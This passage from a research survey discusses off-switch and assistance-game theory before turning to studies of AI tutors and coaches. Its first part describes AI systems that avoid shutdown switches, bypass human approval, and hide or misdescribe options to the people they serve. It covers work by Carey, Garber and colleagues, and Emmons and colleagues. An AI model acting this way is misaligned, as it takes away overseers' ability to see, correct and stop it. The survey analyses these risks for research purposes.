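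Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops asking when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen long before it is certain. It can also predict this and protect itself in advance. Yudkowsky believes that any learning rule people currently know how to write down would settle on something far from human values. If somebody found a correct rule, the machine would be safe because its goals would be right, but people would still be unable to switch it off.

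According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence can correct. If it can't, Russell's replies succeed. But those replies mostly concern how good the machine's beliefs would become, and people want an off switch for cases where those beliefs are wrong. Yudkowsky has the better argument about the switch. He argues that an uncertain machine will leave the switch working only while it expects to gain more by learning from people than it would lose by being off.

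### A minus sign in the wrong place

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how small an error can remove the incentive. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth

$$2 - 52\,\theta$$

where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky option is therefore worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both numbers are higher than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the person recommends.

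If the other 90% of robots always choose correctly, they earn 1.5 on average. The faulty ones average −24, which brings the overall average down to −1.05. Adding a shutdown instruction partway along the risky path doesn't help. The faulty robot is uncertain about θ, but carrying on looks good under every value it considers possible, so nothing the person does can persuade it to stop. In off-switch game terms, *U* is always positive and the robot gains nothing by deferring.

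Carey then tries some repairs:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown instruction | The person can order the safe option and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9 |
| The same, but the robot can avoid the place where the switch works | The faulty robot goes round it, and the average is negative again |
| Pay the robot a large reward for shutting down | Working robots shut down too, so nobody gains anything |
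| Pay it whatever it would have earned by carrying on | This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit |

The small benefit in the last row could come from reusing the switch's parts for something else. Rewarding a machine for shutdown also conflicts with the requirement that a safe machine neither block nor cause its own shutdown. This requirement comes from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which models the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game.

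An assistant could check for errors by measuring how well it predicts people, but Carey describes a fault this check would miss. Suppose the assistant's software treats a good action and a bad one as the same. Its predictions are perfect while it watches the person choose the good action, but it carries out the bad one every time it takes over.

Carey proposes a design in which fewer parts have to work correctly for the machine to shut down. This is a reply to the defense of assistance games that no design survives every bug. A small, separate module would watch for shutdown instructions and override everything else, and engineers could check its code rigorously. The rest of the system would still need an incentive to leave the module alone, even when its prior or reward function is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't provide one.

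Preserving the switch isn't enough, either. Lazarski and Fisac's block-building robot had no switch to disable, yet none of the moves available to the person could stop it from building the wrong shape.

### When each side sees different things

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows and more. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files and an assistant has code for the job. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

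| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for permission, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The average is then

$$\frac{3 - 1 + 0 + 5}{4} = 1.75$$

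So an assistant that shares the person's goal exactly, and works with a perfectly rational person, should sometimes bypass them.

Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, it can make all the decisions. An assistant can therefore always defer to a better-informed person, and need never defer to a less informed one. The results are less intuitive when each side knows something the other doesn't. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits if the person can see only the first digit of the version number. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average rises from 1 to 1.33. This happens because the person can now infer from the assistant's waiting which type of code it has, and can make better use of that information when they know the full version number.

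Talking can solve the problem. If the assistant in the original example could say "legacy" or "modern", it could always defer, and the average would rise to 2. But when an assistant can't report everything it knows, a little more communication may make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which an assistant that always waits would hardly ever wait if it were allowed one more message.

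By definition, the assistant bypasses the person only when doing so raises the person's expected payoff. Garber and colleagues argue that this can still be a problem, because a payoff function rarely captures everything people care about. For example, someone might accept a lower payoff in return for being asked.

### When an assistant has reason to limit what people see

People can correct a machine only if they can see what it is doing. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether an assistant that shares a person's goal would ever reduce what that person sees. They count an action as interference if another action would have had the same effects and let the person see more. They prove that the best assistant must sometimes interfere.

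The assistant may hide options because it knows something that it can't say. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software packages, and only the assistant knows which ones will work on the computer. If it can't send a message, the best it can do is hide the ones that won't. This reason disappears if the assistant has no private information or can communicate freely. A person who knows that the assistant hides only unsuitable packages learns more from the shortened list than from the full one, so they gain information from the policy as a whole even though each omission hides something from them.

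An assistant may also misdescribe the options to learn what a person prefers. If people simply pick the best option in front of them, a false description can reveal a preference that the true choice would not. This is unnecessary if people can state their preferences and both sides can communicate freely. It is also unnecessary if the person plays the game optimally, although that could require an unnatural code, such as picking the left-hand option to signal a liking for something that isn't on offer.

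The remaining reason is human error, which applies even when neither side has private information. Someone has to choose between two settings. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, so its reader expects that setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because such a person often chooses wrongly when they know the difference is only 1. The summary has no advantage for a person who never errs.

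Emmons and colleagues also simulated a choice among five products. When the simulated person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four of the five, in effect choosing for them. When the person was more reliable, hiding products had a drawback, because it also removed information that only the person had. An assistant with no private information did best by hiding nothing when the person was reasonably reliable.

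All of this interference is for the person's benefit, and people who know the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs, though less certain ones. But real users seldom know the policy, so a helpful omission and a harmful one may look the same to them, and neither gives them much reason to switch the assistant off.

### From theorems to trained machines

The inequality behind the off-switch game is a theorem, and so are the results about who should decide when two sides know different things. These theorems apply to players who calculate perfectly and agree on the rules. Most of the results about bypassing people and hiding things from them show only that there is a game in which the best assistant does this. They establish that an assistant can share a person's goal and still behave this way, but not how common such behaviour would be. Garber and colleagues ask whether their examples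 resemble situations that arise often. Carey's robots are also constructed examples, and Emmons and colleagues used a formula to simulate people.

It is also unclear how far the theorems apply to current systems. Astral Codex Ten points out that developers train neural networks by rewarding good results, and that this process has no obvious place for a probability distribution over human goals. Russell replies that this is true only of deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with methods that people can program more directly.

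Other ways to make a machine obedient don't depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of utilities is enough to make an agent accept correction in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a suggestion by the researcher Paul Christiano that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could make deference a stable trait. Because this claim is about training, researchers can test it on real models without first deciding whether those models have beliefs about human goals.

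Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant comes closer to Russell's design, since it was a trained system that kept probabilities over possible houses and revised them when players corrected it. This supports the idea that an uncertain machine can treat a correction as information. The assistant had no off switch to disable, so the work doesn't test whether such a machine would leave one alone.

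## Tutoring: when the person's goal is to manage without help

A pupil with a test on Friday gets stuck on an equation and asks a chatbot for the answer. If the chatbot gives it, the pupil doesn't learn to solve equations without help, which they will have to do in the test. By most of the measures in earlier sections, this is still excellent help, because the assistant did what the pupil asked, saved them effort and finished the exercise.

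The conflict is between two reward functions. One scores the work while the assistant is helping, and the other scores what the learner can do once it has gone. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*, give the first to the learner and the second to the coach. In simplified form:

$$R_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \qquad R_{\text{alone}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a^L_t)\Big]$$

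Both use the same score *r*, but $a_t$ is the action the learner and the machine produce together, and $a^L_t$ is the action the learner takes with the help switched off.

Suppose a pupil who gets answers from the assistant scores 10 out of 10 on the homework and 3 out of 10 on the test, while a pupil who gets hints scores 7 and 6. If the pupil cares *w* times as much about the test as about the homework, answers are worth 10 + 3*w* and hints are worth 7 + 6*w*. Hints are better when *w* is above 1.

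Wang and colleagues conclude that coaching is a non-cooperative game and so falls outside assistance games, where both players share one reward. This holds for a learner who only wants a good result today. But many learners want to learn, and an assistance game still fits them, with *w* as part of the hidden θ. It is hard to infer *w* from behaviour, because a pupil who cares a great deal about the test may still ask for the answer at ten at night. Designers of tutoring programs mostly avoid this inference by assuming that *w* is large, and their programs infer what the pupil knows instead.

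### Following a solution and following a skill

A *student model* is a tutor's estimate of what a learner knows, misunderstands and is trying to do. Designers of classic tutoring programs, such as the Cognitive Tutor for school mathematics, built these models with two techniques.

*Model tracing* follows the pupil through a single exercise. The designers write down the rules that lead to correct solutions, along with common faulty rules, and the program looks for a rule that would produce each line the pupil enters. For example, given the equation 3(2 + 5x) = 21, a pupil who writes 6 + 15x = 21 has multiplied out the brackets correctly. One who writes 6 + 5x = 21 has multiplied only the first term, which matches a known faulty rule, so the tutor can point to the second term. A third pupil divides both sides by 3 and writes 2 + 5x = 7. This is a different but correct plan, and the next hint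 should be about subtracting 2 rather than multiplying out brackets. Model tracing therefore infers goals one line of algebra at a time. Like other methods that rely on a fixed list, it can infer very little from a line that matches none of its rules.

*Knowledge tracing* follows one skill across many exercises. In its standard Bayesian form, the pupil either knows the skill or doesn't, and the tutor keeps a probability that they do. The calculation needs four numbers. Suppose the probability that the pupil already knows the skill is 0.4. A pupil who knows it slips and answers wrongly with probability 0.1, and one who doesn't know it guesses correctly with probability 0.2. After each exercise, a pupil who didn't know the skill learns it with probability 0.1. If the pupil answers correctly, Bayes' rule gives

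$$P(\text{known} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.36}{0.48} = 0.75$$

The chance of learning then raises this to

$$0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.775$$

A second correct answer raises the probability to about 0.945, while a wrong one lowers it to 0.37. A tutor that moves on at 0.95 would set one more exercise after two correct answers.

The second step of the calculation has no counterpart in the example of the two cups, where the user's goal stayed the same while the robot worked out what it was. A tutor's job is to change what the pupil knows.

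The guess rate applies only to a pupil working alone. With a chatbot open in another window, a pupil who doesn't know the skill might answer correctly 90% of the time, as often as one who does. A correct answer is then no evidence that the pupil knows the skill, so the tutor's estimate stays at 0.4.

### Working out what a learner misunderstands

Rafferty and several co-authors have used the mathematics of goal inference to diagnose pupils' misunderstandings and to choose what to teach. For diagnosis, they use inverse planning to infer which steps the pupil thinks are allowed, rather than what the pupil wants. For example, a pupil who believes that a term keeps its sign when it crosses the equals sign will see 3x = 6 + 2 as a sensible next line after 2 + 3x = 6.

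Rafferty and colleagues describe a person's skill at algebra with six numbers. Four cover the rules for moving terms, dividing by a coefficient, multiplying out brackets and combining terms. The fifth is accuracy in arithmetic. The sixth is β from the Boltzmann formula, which here measures planning, so a low value may mean that the person takes steps that don't help solve the equation or gives up. The program starts with a prior that favours competence, and it needs a set of the person's worked solutions before it can give a useful diagnosis.

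Some evidence suggests that such diagnoses are reasonably accurate. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015) reports two laboratory experiments in which the method inferred people's beliefs about a simple environment roughly as accurately as human observers did. Some tasks reveal more than others, and Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, includes a method for predicting how much a game will reveal about its players. In a concept-learning game, the best designs yielded up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

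A diagnosis doesn't necessarily help anyone learn. Rafferty and colleagues recruited 200 adults online, of whom 164 finished all three sessions. In the first session, everyone solved 24 equations and the program estimated their skills. In the second, they watched a short video about one skill and practised it. Half worked on the skill the program rated weakest, and the others on a skill picked at random. In the third session, they solved another 24 equations. The average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6, but the group given their weakest skill didn't improve reliably more than the group given a random one.

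One likely reason is that 35% of the participants had already mastered every skill and 14% had mastered none, so the choice of topic made little difference to them. Among the remaining 51%, people with targeted practice gained 5.3 correct answers and people with random practice gained 3.0. This is encouraging, but the researchers examined this subgroup after finding no overall effect. With a slightly stricter definition of mastery, the gains were 4.2 and 2.7, and the difference was only marginally significant.

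### Choosing what to teach

A tutor that is unsure what a learner knows can spend time finding out or get on with teaching. *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning* (2016), by Rafferty and three co-authors, treats this choice as a POMDP whose hidden state is the learner's current understanding. The tutor can show an example, which may teach the learner but doesn't show what they know; set a quiz, which only tests them; or ask a question and then give the right answer, which does both. It weighs the time each action takes, aiming for the learner to master the concept as soon as possible.

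Suppose a lesson takes 10 minutes and always works, while a perfectly reliable quiz takes 2. If the tutor thinks the learner has a 40% chance of knowing the material already, giving the quiz first takes

$$2 + 0.6 \times 10 = 8$$

minutes on average, so the quiz is worth setting. If the chance is only 10%, the average is 11 minutes and the tutor should start the lesson. The break-even point is 20%. Hindsight optimisation, which never acts just to learn something, would skip the quiz.

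The experiments used two small tasks. In one, people learned which number each letter stood for. In the other, they had to discover a rule such as "odd numbers" or "numbers between 15 and 25". Planning with a model of the learner sped up learning compared with baseline methods.

It is less clear how much of this comes from careful planning. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, repeated the simulations, without human learners, and mostly reproduced the results for the letter task. In the number task, the planning tutors beat random teaching but had no clear advantage over a simpler tutor that always chose the most informative action. They also found a familiar kind of misspecification: a tutor that modelled the learner as weighing every possible concept tended to overestimate what simulated learners could do and did not detect when its estimate was wrong.

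Human teachers don't follow the optimal plan either. *Ask or Tell* compared people with a POMDP teacher in a task where they helped a student build a tower of coloured blocks. People favoured asking questions, even when this cost them money.

### Tutoring software before chatbots

Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review found that programs with a student model, known as intelligent tutoring systems, were about as effective as human tutors. The result applies to whole programs, which combine a student model with good exercises, hints and immediate feedback.

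The evidence is weaker for adaptive choice of material, the part of tutoring that depends most directly on a student model. Chung, Zhang and colleagues list 31 experiments on it in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. By their classification, 14 found a significant benefit, 12 found none, and five had mixed results or found a benefit only under some conditions. Several of the successful systems were compared with weak alternatives, such as problems in random order, and some studies measured time taken or completion instead of test scores.

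The Cognitive Tutor trials on the list also had uneven results. Two studies with 400 to 500 ninth-graders each found higher test scores, but two others, with 541 and 1,640 pupils, did not. The largest evaluation had mixed results among 18,700 high-school pupils and no significant effect among 6,800 younger ones. Some of these trials also included teacher training, so any gains in those trials can't be credited to the software alone.

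### What happens when the chatbot goes away

Language models can explain almost any school topic, but they will also do a pupil's homework if asked. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested how using one affects learning among nearly a thousand high-school pupils in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with GPT Base, a plain GPT-4 chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, the same model with instructions to give teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. A third group had no chatbot. All three groups then took a test without help. The table compares the two chatbot groups with the third.

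| Assistant during practice | Score in practice | Score on the test without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

An engineer who measured only the practice sessions would have judged both assistants a success. But pupils relied too heavily on the plain chatbot and learned less than if they had worked alone. The guarded version largely removed that harm and more than doubled practice scores. However, KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils who used it did no better on the test than those who had practised without any technology.

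A plain chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A random half could use any AI tool, and the researchers gave them ChatGPT with GPT-4o, now an old model. All the students then took tests without help. Immediately afterwards, those who'd had access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and they wrote better essays without help.

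The two trials differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. The students in Turkey did exercises with answers they could copy. The undergraduates had to understand a text and knew that a test would follow, and most used the chatbot for explanations. Contractor and Reyes classified 61% of the AI users as working with the tool, 9% as having it do the work and 27% as doing both. The students who had the AI write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage had disappeared a week later. This fits the idea of two reward functions, but the comparison between types of use is weak because students chose how to use the tool and 9% of the AI users is probably fewer than ten people.

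Contractor and Reyes also cite mixed findings from the workplace. Software developers who used AI to learn a new programming library did substantially worse on a later test without it. A drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers, but not that of junior ones.

Other trials have compared AI with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports one that Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi ran with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had support from LearnLM, a language model trained for teaching, solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for pupils who chatted only with human tutors. The tutors particularly liked the questions it drafted to make pupils think. The trial was small and exploratory, but success on later topics is much better evidence of learning than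 success on the exercise a pupil is getting help with.

*StudentBench* (2026), a far larger study, measured the progress of 2,383 people on questions from the GRE, an admission test for graduate study, after AI tutoring, human tutoring or none. The AI tutors produced gains statistically equivalent to those of expert human tutors. One did so for about half a cent per percentage point gained, compared with $4.81 for a human. The AI tutors differed in planning lessons, writing practice problems and holding a conversation, so the result doesn't extend to every chatbot.

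Meta-analyses of such studies are generally positive but provide little evidence about lasting effects. Chung and colleagues describe one that covers 51 experiments with ChatGPT and found a benefit on average, with large differences between studies. About 70% of the studies of learning performance lasted eight weeks or less, and a typical group had around 35 students. Another meta-analysis, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, detected no significant difference between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, perhaps because the teaching tasks rarely needed the stronger model.

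### Is it the student model that helps?

None of the chatbot trials described so far tested a student model separately. A language model can learn something about a pupil from the conversation, but only if the pupil says something revealing. Taking instructions works well for fetching a cup but is a poor basis for teaching. In the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Chung points out that learners often don't know what to ask, because they don't know their own level or where they should push themselves.

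Chung and colleagues therefore had the tutor choose the next problem. They ran a five-month Python course in ten Taipei high schools, where all pupils had the same lessons and chatbot. The chatbot held back answers until a pupil had made a real effort. Half the pupils got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty from four levels.

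Pupils rarely get a program right the first time, often because of a missing bracket, so a tutor using ordinary knowledge tracing would have recorded that nobody ever learned anything. Chung and colleagues replaced "knows it or doesn't" with three numbers: where the pupil started, how good they could become with practice, and how fast they were improving. As evidence, a language model counted serious attempts, ignoring changes that only tidied the spacing, and judged whether the pupil was asking the chatbot for explanations or for answers. Like the helper in the simulated apartments, the algorithm used a particle filter to keep many guesses about the person. It then simulated possible sequences of problems, picked the most promising and set the first problem in it.

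In the main analysis of 770 pupils, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a handwritten exam, or about 3.5 points out of 100. Beginners gained 0.22 standard deviations, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The pupils were volunteers, as The Hechinger Report notes. The analysis leaves out 154 final-year pupils, for whom the algorithm started a month late. Including them reduces the gain to 0.11 standard deviations, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

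Of these school trials, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of the student model, because only the order of the problems differed. But that order depended on both the estimate of the pupil and the planner that used it, and the comparison group's order didn't adapt at all. Pupils in the adaptive group also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues argue that difficulty alone doesn't explain the gain, because harder problems didn't raise scores overall in a pilot that assigned difficulty at random, but that analysis had only 28 students.

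In their own analysis, engagement accounts for nearly all of the gain. Pupils with the adaptive order finished no more problems but spent longer on them and made more attempts. An accurate estimate of each pupil's ability may have kept the problems at the right difficulty to hold their attention, but any less predictable order might have done the same. A better test would give some pupils sequences that the algorithm had chosen for others, so that both groups saw the same mixture of problems and only the match to the pupil differed. Rafferty and colleagues came close to this in a small comparison of targeted and random practice, and found no overall difference. The case for student models therefore rests on plausible reasoning and promising results in some subgroups, and no trial discussed here shows that the models cause the gains.

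### When a coach should let the learner crash

Physical skills raise the same problem in a sharper form, because a machine that shares the controls can prevent every mistake. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues described a coach for drone racing that learns when to stop preventing them. The learner steers a simulated drone through 12 gates, seeing what its camera sees. The coach blends the learner's command $a^L$ with that of an expert program, π*:

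$$a = \lambda\,\pi^* + (1-\lambda)\,a^L$$

The expert flies the drone at λ = 1 and the learner flies it at λ = 0. The coach sets λ separately for two steering controls, many times a second, based on the drone's position and motion and an estimate of the learner's skill. It keeps a belief about skill at each gate and updates it by Bayes' rule from how long the learner takes to reach that gate. Faster times raise the estimate.

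Wang and colleagues trained the coach on simulated learners, who were Boltzmann-rational with a β that rose with skill. After a success, a learner improved with probability $\alpha_S$, and after a failure with probability $\alpha_F$. If *p* is the chance of success, the chance of improving is

$$p\,\alpha_S + (1-p)\,\alpha_F$$

Suppose a beginner has $\alpha_S$ = 0.3 and $\alpha_F$ = 0.05. Help that raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of improving from 0.10 to 0.25, so the coach should step in. If a better pilot has $\alpha_S$ = 0.1 and $\alpha_F$ = 0.2, help that raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the chance of improving from 0.15 to 0.11, so the coach should hold back and let the pilot sometimes hit gates.

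The coach was rewarded for the change in the learner's skill. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, a coach that makes improvement more likely at every skill level also leads to better performance when the learner acts alone. The trained coach gave beginners more help than it gave more skilled learners, and the amount of help changed sharply around the gates, where a collision is most likely. But the designers built in the assumption that beginners learn most from success and that skilled pilots learn more from failure than beginners do, so the coach's giving skilled pilots less help reflects that assumption and is not a finding about how people learn.

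Thirty-three people, most of whom had never flown a drone, then trained for about 40 minutes, 11 with each of three coaches. One alternative reduced its help on a fixed schedule. The other was a copilot that changed the learner's commands only as much as needed to keep the drone safe and on course. All three gave the same spoken and visual cues. The table shows the average improvement from two solo laps before training to two solo laps afterwards.

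| Coach | Reduction in lap time | Fewer failures per lap |
|---|---|---|
| Learned when to help | 27.9% | 3.52 |
| Fixed schedule | 11.3% (not significant) | 2.00 |
| Minimal copilot | 6.2% (not significant) | 1.11 (not significant) |

The argument about two reward functions predicts this order, since the copilot, designed to get the learner round the course now, taught the least. However, the differences between the coaches were not statistically significant (p-values from 0.09 to 0.16). Nobody practised without a coach, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came just from 40 minutes of flying. The final laps were also part of the same trial as the training, and Wang and colleagues don't report a later test like the one Contractor and Reyes gave their students after a week.
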